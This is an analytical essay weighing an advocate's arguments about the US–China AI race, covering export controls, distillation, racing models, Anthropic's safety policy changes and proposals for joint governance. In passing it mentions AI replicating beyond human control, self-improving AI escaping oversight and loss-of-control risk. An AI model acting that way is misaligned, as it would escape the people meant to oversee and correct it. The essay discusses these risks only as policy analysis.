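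Many buyers don't need the most capable models. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, says Chinese models do about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. This supports Graylin's claim that "good enough" AI can win a large market. The remaining quarter may still be important, though, since the hardest tasks presumably include AI research.

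Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI, while China spends $50–80 billion and comes within two or three percent of American performance on benchmarks. His essays put American spending at over $800 billion. The Chinese figure is plausible, given that Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Private investment, which is a different measure, is also far higher in America, at $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by crypto.news.

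America spends over ten times as much as China and leads by two or three percent, but much of the money buys capacity to serve customers rather than to train models. Graylin told Shao that the building boom is based on forecasts of customer use, and that people mistakenly confuse this with training. He makes the same mistake when he compares the total spending with benchmark scores.

### Did export controls backfire?

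Graylin's main evidence that the controls backfired is DeepSeek. On the podcast he said that the company grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought a cluster of about a thousand AI chips for trading. When Beijing restricted that kind of trading, High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the chips for AI instead. American visa policy had made it hard for top Chinese graduates to leave, so Liang could hire them. And because American rules allowed DeepSeek only weakened chips, its engineers had to find ways to get more out of them. Graylin concludes that DeepSeek was as much a product of American policy as of Chinese policy.

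Other analysts support the last step. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that a shortage of computing power led Chinese laboratories to find a much more efficient way for a model to calculate how each piece of text relates to the others. Stanford researchers also attribute China's preference for efficient designs to the chip controls, according to The Decoder.

This shows that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but not that it left China better off. A method that gets more work out of a thousand chips would also help someone with a million, and DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too. The controls backfired only if Chinese laboratories would have made worse models with all the chips they wanted.

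The case is stronger for the chip industry itself. Graylin was working in China when Washington imposed the restrictions, and he says the Chinese government called his friends at semiconductor companies there the next day to offer money and customers. China then required data centers to buy some of their chips from domestic companies. Companies whose products were three to five years behind now had revenue to improve them.

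His most striking example is a Chinese food delivery company that, he says, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. He didn't name the company, but the description fits Meituan. The figures come from his remarks in conversation, not from the developer. He also said the model was about as large as Anthropic's leading one, but that must be a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. If the rest is right, Huawei's chips are good enough to train a model a few months behind the frontier.

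China may not be able to make enough chips. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," Triolo, Graylin's co-author on the 2025 essay, said in an article carried by Egypt Independent. Defenders of the export controls, such as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that Chinese chipmakers cannot make up the shortfall.

Chinese developers also complain about the chip shortage. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) publicly said China had only a slim chance of catching up, and cited the chip controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia's chips, so their pessimism may be tactical. According to Shao, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions when Kimi K3 became popular because it was running out of chips to serve subscribers.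 That decision is harder to explain as lobbying, because it meant turning away paying customers.

The controls therefore seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. Graylin judges the controls by the quality of China's best model. But if he is right that China's real aim is to spread AI through its economy, how much AI it can run matters more, because widespread use requires many chips.

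He overstates how complete the controls were when he writes that the gap narrowed "even with full denial in place." Chinese companies also got American computing power by smuggling chips and by renting them in data centers abroad. The narrowing is therefore fair evidence against the policy as Washington ran it, but weak evidence about stricter enforcement.

### Copying from American models

Chinese companies also used American models to develop their own through distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains a cheaper one on the answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale since 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement"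 of these companies' strategy. They also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate the training cost of its famous model, which the company had put at $5.6 million.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless." A Fudan University commentary, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), describes distillation as a technique the whole industry accepts. Graylin similarly argues that nearly all laboratories distill one another's models, and that Chinese ones get caught more often because American companies can monitor who uses their closed models. He mentions that Cursor presented a coding model as its own after adapting it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He also doubts that theft explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

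Those papers are good evidence that Chinese laboratories could build strong models unaided, but not that they did. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Just Security's readers that distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, which is a more moderate claim than the agencies make and more plausible than either extreme.

Distillation supports one of Graylin's arguments and weakens another. If rivals can copy a model by asking it questions, a lead is hard to keep, as he says. But then China's closeness depends partly on access to American models, so it is weaker evidence about whether denying China chips works. A laboratory that withheld its best model would also be much harder to keep up with.

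### Is China racing to AGI?

"China is not racing to AGI," Graylin writes in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*. "It is racing to diffusion." His best evidence is the "AI Plus" initiative. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines for it in August 2025 that call for 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices across six key sectors by 2027, and 90% by 2030. On the podcast, Graylin spoke of getting every company to adopt AI and gave looser dates, four or five years for the first target and nine or ten for the second. The dates in his essay are more reliable. The adoption figures are only targets, and Chinese companies could pursue something more ambitious while their government promotes adoption.

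He also points to Nvidia's H200 chip, which he says is about twice as good as Huawei's best. President Trump approved its sale to China, but Beijing required companies to get permission to buy it. Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia had sold none there by May 2026. Graylin argues that a country racing to AGI would have bought the chips, so Beijing must care more about independence than about being a few months faster.

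This is good evidence that China's government isn't in a sprint, but it could still be in a longer race. If it expects to compete for decades and fears that Washington will cut off its chip supply again, it might well accept slower progress on models now to build its own chip industry. Triolo thinks the decision puts Beijing in a difficult position because it needs advanced chips in the near term. The government, not the laboratories, refused the chips. If the analyst's suspicion about January's warnings is right, Alibaba and Tencent wanted Nvidia's chips and their own government was obstructing them.

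The laboratories' stated aims fit Graylin's claim badly. Shao had already named founders she considered serious about AGI. She also told him that Alibaba now talks publicly about superintelligence, and that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described his team as "stubborn AGI purists." She does think Chinese founders worry more about whether they can afford to run a model and whether it works on the hardware they have, but she thinks this may be partly because they have less money and fewer chips.

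If she is right, that is awkward for Graylin, who wants Washington to relax the controls and reassures readers that China isn't chasing AGI. If scarcity is part of what keeps Chinese laboratories focused on practical uses, selling them more chips could make them race harder.

### Are open models a strategy or an accident?

Graylin's descriptions of China's open-weight releases seem to conflict. In May 2026 he called them "an emergent outcome of commercial competition, not a directed national strategy." In June he wrote that open source "is industrial policy."

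The two accounts are mostly compatible. On the podcast he said that Liang released DeepSeek's model because he believed in open source, and that the government scolded him for giving away something so good. When the world reacted well, officials decided they liked it, and other companies followed. By this account, companies started the practice and the state adopted it later. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes the later stage, in which China has organized around open development and rapid deployment with sustained state support.

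"Industrial policy" is still the wrong term for much of what Graylin lists in June. Alibaba, for example, gives away Qwen to sell cloud services, which is an ordinary business plan. By August he was again denying that the releases are a state campaign. As new evidence, he told Shao that China's commerce ministry has been asking companies about limits on foreign downloads of their most advanced models. Tencent and ByteDance already keep some of their models closed. If Beijing does impose limits, American and other foreign developers could lose access to the newest Chinese models, and the platform race that Graylin thinks China is winning would change considerably.

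## The safety record: what racing does and what the two countries could agree

If China is several months behind and its government isn't racing, the United States has some room to be careful. Graylin thinks the narrative of a race keeps Washington from using it, and that most of the dangers Washington should guard against also threaten China.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin names four main risks: criminals and terrorists misusing AI, many people losing their jobs, economic power collecting in a few hands, and military conflicts escalating. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he put the chance that hackers and terrorists will use AI to create instability at 100%. He considers this a much bigger risk than an attack by one state on another, because governments fear retaliation and some terrorists welcome it. He gave a "terminator scenario" a lower but "non-zero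 chance." He expects AI to align itself with human interests as it improves, which helps explain the lower estimate.

Graylin's ranking of risks by probability doesn't show how important each one is. Criminals already use AI, so the 100% estimate is sound, but it covers everything from bank fraud to an engineered pandemic. A 5% chance of permanently losing control of AI would matter more than the certainty of many frauds. Some researchers think the danger from misaligned superintelligence is so large that only an international halt would be an acceptable response, and they would say Graylin's list leaves out the main risk.

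His confidence about states also has a gap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides an AGI race into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. Deterrence has held between countries that both had nuclear weapons, so Graylin's reassurance fits the last phase best. When one country is on the cusp, the other might see a reason to strike before it is too late.

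Graylin also fears that an economic crash could lead to war. By his figures, a gigawatt of data center capacity cost $10–12 billion two or three years ago and now costs $45–50 billion, while the price of AI output keeps falling. If the AI boom collapses, he expects lost jobs and unrest to make war much more likely, and civil war "very likely."

This is the weakest of his warnings. The dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis destroyed trillions of dollars without starting a war between great powers or an American civil war. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin relies on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that no government withstood a movement that mobilized 3.5% of the population at its peak event. That would be about 12 million Americans. AI may well threaten more than 12 million jobs, but most people who fear for their jobs don't join an uprising.

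### How racing could raise the risk

Graylin's most familiar complaint is that companies use China to argue against regulation, which leaves fewer checks on what they release. He also gives an example of competition undoing caution. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, but on benchmarks he cites, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. If those benchmarks are right, Anthropic's restraint gave the world very little extra time.

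Graylin told the podcast that, because of the race, a federal program he called Project Genesis is opening "all the national lab data" to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The American national laboratories hold nuclear, chemical and biological data. He thinks sharing it is reckless because these companies leak their own code, and he wants it kept with people who have guarded such secrets well for decades.

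"All" is probably too strong, because the November 2025 order that set up the program, officially the Genesis Mission, requires security vetting and compliance with classification rules. The national laboratories' record is also worse than he suggests. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, which helps explain why the American nuclear monopoly lasted only the four years that Graylin often cites. Still, every additional organization that holds a dangerous recipe is another place to steal it from.

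He also blames the race for silence between the governments. Both published national AI plans in July 2025, and neither mentions the other country. "Every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening," he writes. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, similarly argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship.

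But chip controls and safety talks have coexisted. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two governments held AI talks in Geneva and agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. Both happened in 2024, when sweeping chip controls were already in force.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race could reduce safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins.

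If the winner's AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to its rivals. A disaster gives every team 0, so when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *L*. The trailing team can overtake only by setting its safety level slightly more than *L* below the leader's level, *s*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *L* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of the value it loses when its rival wins instead. Overtaking is therefore better whenever *s* is above *L*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below *L*/*e* to stay ahead.

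| Lead (*L*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

The first three rows support Graylin's argument, since the same race becomes much safer when the teams care less about losing. The last row supports his opponents, because a narrower lead makes the race more dangerous. If China really is only two or three months behind, that is an argument for pulling further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued roughly this in 2024, saying that a healthy American lead would leave a margin for getting safety right. However, doubling the lead while also doubling the enmity leaves safety unchanged, and export controls could easily do both.

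Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The effect of openness between rivals therefore depends heavily on what they reveal. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners, but being able to check that the rival is being careful might not.

The model assumes that one team wins and that the win is worth having, which Graylin denies. He can still use it to describe people who believe there is a prize, because that belief is enough to make them hurry. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product better, since customers want an AI system that does what they ask.

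### What Anthropic did

Anthropic is a good test case because it presents itself as unusually careful. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 safety policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviewers, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." This is almost exactly what the model predicts.

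Competition from China explains little of it directly, because OpenAI and Google were much closer competitors to Anthropic than any Chinese laboratory was. Anthropic would have faced the same American rivals even if the US had a perfect treaty with China.

The indirect effect is larger. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help. A federal law could slow all the American companies at once, but opponents of such a law often cite China. Transformer quotes an essay opposing safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance. Rivalry between companies creates the pressure to cut corners, and the argument about China helps keep Washington from relieving that pressure.

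Even so, the race hasn't stopped Washington from intervening. Graylin told the podcast that within days of a supposedly voluntary executive order in 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic take a model offline over its hacking abilities. OpenAI then had to get official approval for each customer of GPT-5.6. He objects that these interventions covered only security and left out matters such as deepfakes, addiction and liability.

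On November 18, the Center for AI Safety and many prominent figures published the "MisAnthropic Statement." It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #86* (2026) that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement was published and raised over $81 billion.

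The signatories don't agree on a remedy. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants faster AI development, among them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more measured in October, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment."

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A simple theory of racing would not predict this delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, and that Amodei denied the delay was a response to any particular incident. He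 made the announcement in a sequel to a September essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he had called for a slowdown in the September essay.

So a company in a close race can still choose to slow down. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic is free to decide differently next time, which its old promise to pause was meant to make harder.

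### Would China slow down?

Graylin points to China's AI rules in answer to American executives, who often say that China won't slow down if the United States does. By his count, the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked 700 or 800 models before release. Developers have to label AI-generated material and follow rules about the sources of their training data. Other rules target addictive content and AI companions that pose as girlfriends or boyfriends, and laboratories are liable for harm they cause.

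Independent sources broadly support this. Perry World House finds that China has adopted AI laws more aggressively than the United States, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite research that contrasts China's licensing of certain systems with American reliance on prohibitions. But China has adopted these laws piecemeal. The Wire China reported in 2025 that the country still had no broad, foundational AI law, though the State Council had been working on one since mid-2023.

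Much of this regulation has little to do with catastrophe. The technical standard that developers use to test chatbots begins its list of risks with violations of "core socialist values," and the rules on humanlike AI came from worries about addiction and dependence. The main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and internal use, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it to build a better one without registering anything.

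Official concern has widened since then. In September 2025, the authorities updated their AI safety framework, which now warns that AI could make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop and could replicate itself beyond human control. In November 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the national planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

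It is too early to know whether these warnings and plans will restrain anyone, but they make it hard to argue that Beijing doesn't take the danger seriously.

China's existing AI rules may show that America could regulate without falling behind, but even strict rules would be almost no evidence that China would slow its frontier work if America slowed or paused its own. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's chips is slightly better evidence, although Beijing wanted independence from America, not safer AI.

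How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. With a lead of four to eight months, a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it, even if China kept going at full speed. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. But no American government is likely to accept a pause of several years without a way to check that China had paused too.

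### What the two governments have said to each other

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. The documents predate the second Trump administration, which revoked one of the main American ones, and similar wording doesn't mean that either country is willing to accept limits. Still, the overlap suggests that negotiators wouldn't have to begin by arguing over what the risks are.

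Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Trump said afterwards that the governments were "considering establishing some kind of mechanism on guardrails," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol on AI safety." Graylin thought the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Two weeks later he complained that nobody was "walking through the door" the summit had opened.

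Bessent thinks China is willing to talk because America leads. In the June Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, he describes China as "trailing substantially." If America's lead is the reason China is willing to talk, Graylin's advice to relax the competition could weaken the talks he wants.

In The Cipher Brief, Graylin recommends nuclear arms control as a precedent, but its history doesn't settle whether a lead helps a country get an agreement. A lead seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only America had the bomb. The two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America was far ahead, and to limit their missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

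Graylin's favorite precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thinks it worked because scientists agreed on the threat, substitutes existed and governments could verify compliance. He believes scientists can reach similar agreement on AI safety, laboratories can provide substitutes, and governments can work together on verification. This is optimistic, because experts disagree widely about runaway AI, and Graylin himself ranks it low among the risks. A refrigerator also works about as well with a different coolant, but someone who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power won't accept a "good enough" AI model as a substitute.

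### The proposals and their problems

Graylin's most modest proposals deal with misuse. He wants hotlines that both sides will answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for an attack by the other country. Getting both sides to answer is hard. In February 2023, after America shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary. Even when both sides do answer, neither can use a hotline to verify that the other is telling the truth about who attacked.

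He also wants each country to warn the other about security holes in its banks and power grids. But spies and soldiers will want to keep a hole in a rival's grid secret because it is useful to them. Flaws in software that both countries depend on would be an easier place to start, since leaving them open endangers both.

His proposal on biology is more promising. Designing a dangerous virus or protein is getting easier, and Graylin points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, has only 93 million parameters and runs on a laptop. But somebody still has to make the molecule, so he wants synthesis machines to block anything that matches a list of dangerous signatures. He thinks this is feasible because all the machines come from America or China. That isn't quite true, since the French company DNA Script also makes one, but there are few manufacturers.

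Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use, and that an update caught most but not all of them. But compliance is unusually easy to check, because either government could buy the other's machines and try to order something forbidden, without inspecting any AI laboratories.

"Beyond Rivalry," his 2025 Stanford essay, is much more ambitious. By his own summary, it proposes:

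- a "CERN for AI" for joint research on safety and innovation
- a global pool of training data that represents more of the world
- an "IAEA for AI," modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to regulate advanced AI once it exists
- a "Guardian AI" to protect people from bad actors and from themselves
- a universal basic income that also covers infrastructure such as housing and health care
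- a GI Bill to retrain displaced workers
- a Marshall Plan to help developing countries through the transition

He doesn't expect all of these to start at once.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a CERN for AI as a single civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* adds a design in which outside researchers collaborate openly while in-house teams handle work that needs more security. Graylin's version would build one very capable model, which companies would then adapt for their own customers. He thinks existing data centers would be enough. That might be true for training the model, but serving those customers would still take an enormous number of chips.

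Each side could also learn from a joint laboratory how to build more dangerous systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests weighing gains in safety against gains in capability, so a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The principle is sensible, but there is no agreed way to measure "25% safer," and a joint frontier model would fail the test almost by definition because its purpose is to be capable.

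The IAEA tracks nuclear material, and the nearest equivalent for an AI inspection agency would be large clusters of chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. But Graylin also argues that better algorithms now matter more than additional chips, and that changing one line of code can bring a five- or tenfold gain. To the extent he is right, inspectors would learn less by counting chips.

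*Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that what America would need to win the race would also support a deal to end it. Monitoring is one example, because a country can't keep a permanent lead unless it can tell whether another is secretly catching up.

The Guardian AI is the hardest proposal to reconcile with the rest of Graylin's thinking. A system able to stop every bad actor in the world would have to overpower any AI they might use, so whoever controlled it would have close to the decisive advantage that he calls a mirage.

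Graylin would also narrow export controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction. The principle is reasonable but difficult to apply to chips, because the same chip can run a hospital's scheduling system or help design a weapon. Controls on specialized equipment and dangerous biological data would fit his principle better.

At home, he proposes taxing automation, for example through a surcharge on commercial AI use, to pay for retraining and basic income. He accepts that this would probably slow adoption, although he also says America needs to compete with China on adoption. He answers that higher prices would push users toward smaller, cheaper models.

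He also wants American laboratories to release open models as good as China's. This could worsen the danger he considers certain, because a laboratory can't recall a model's parameters once it has published them, and both hospitals and terrorists can download them.
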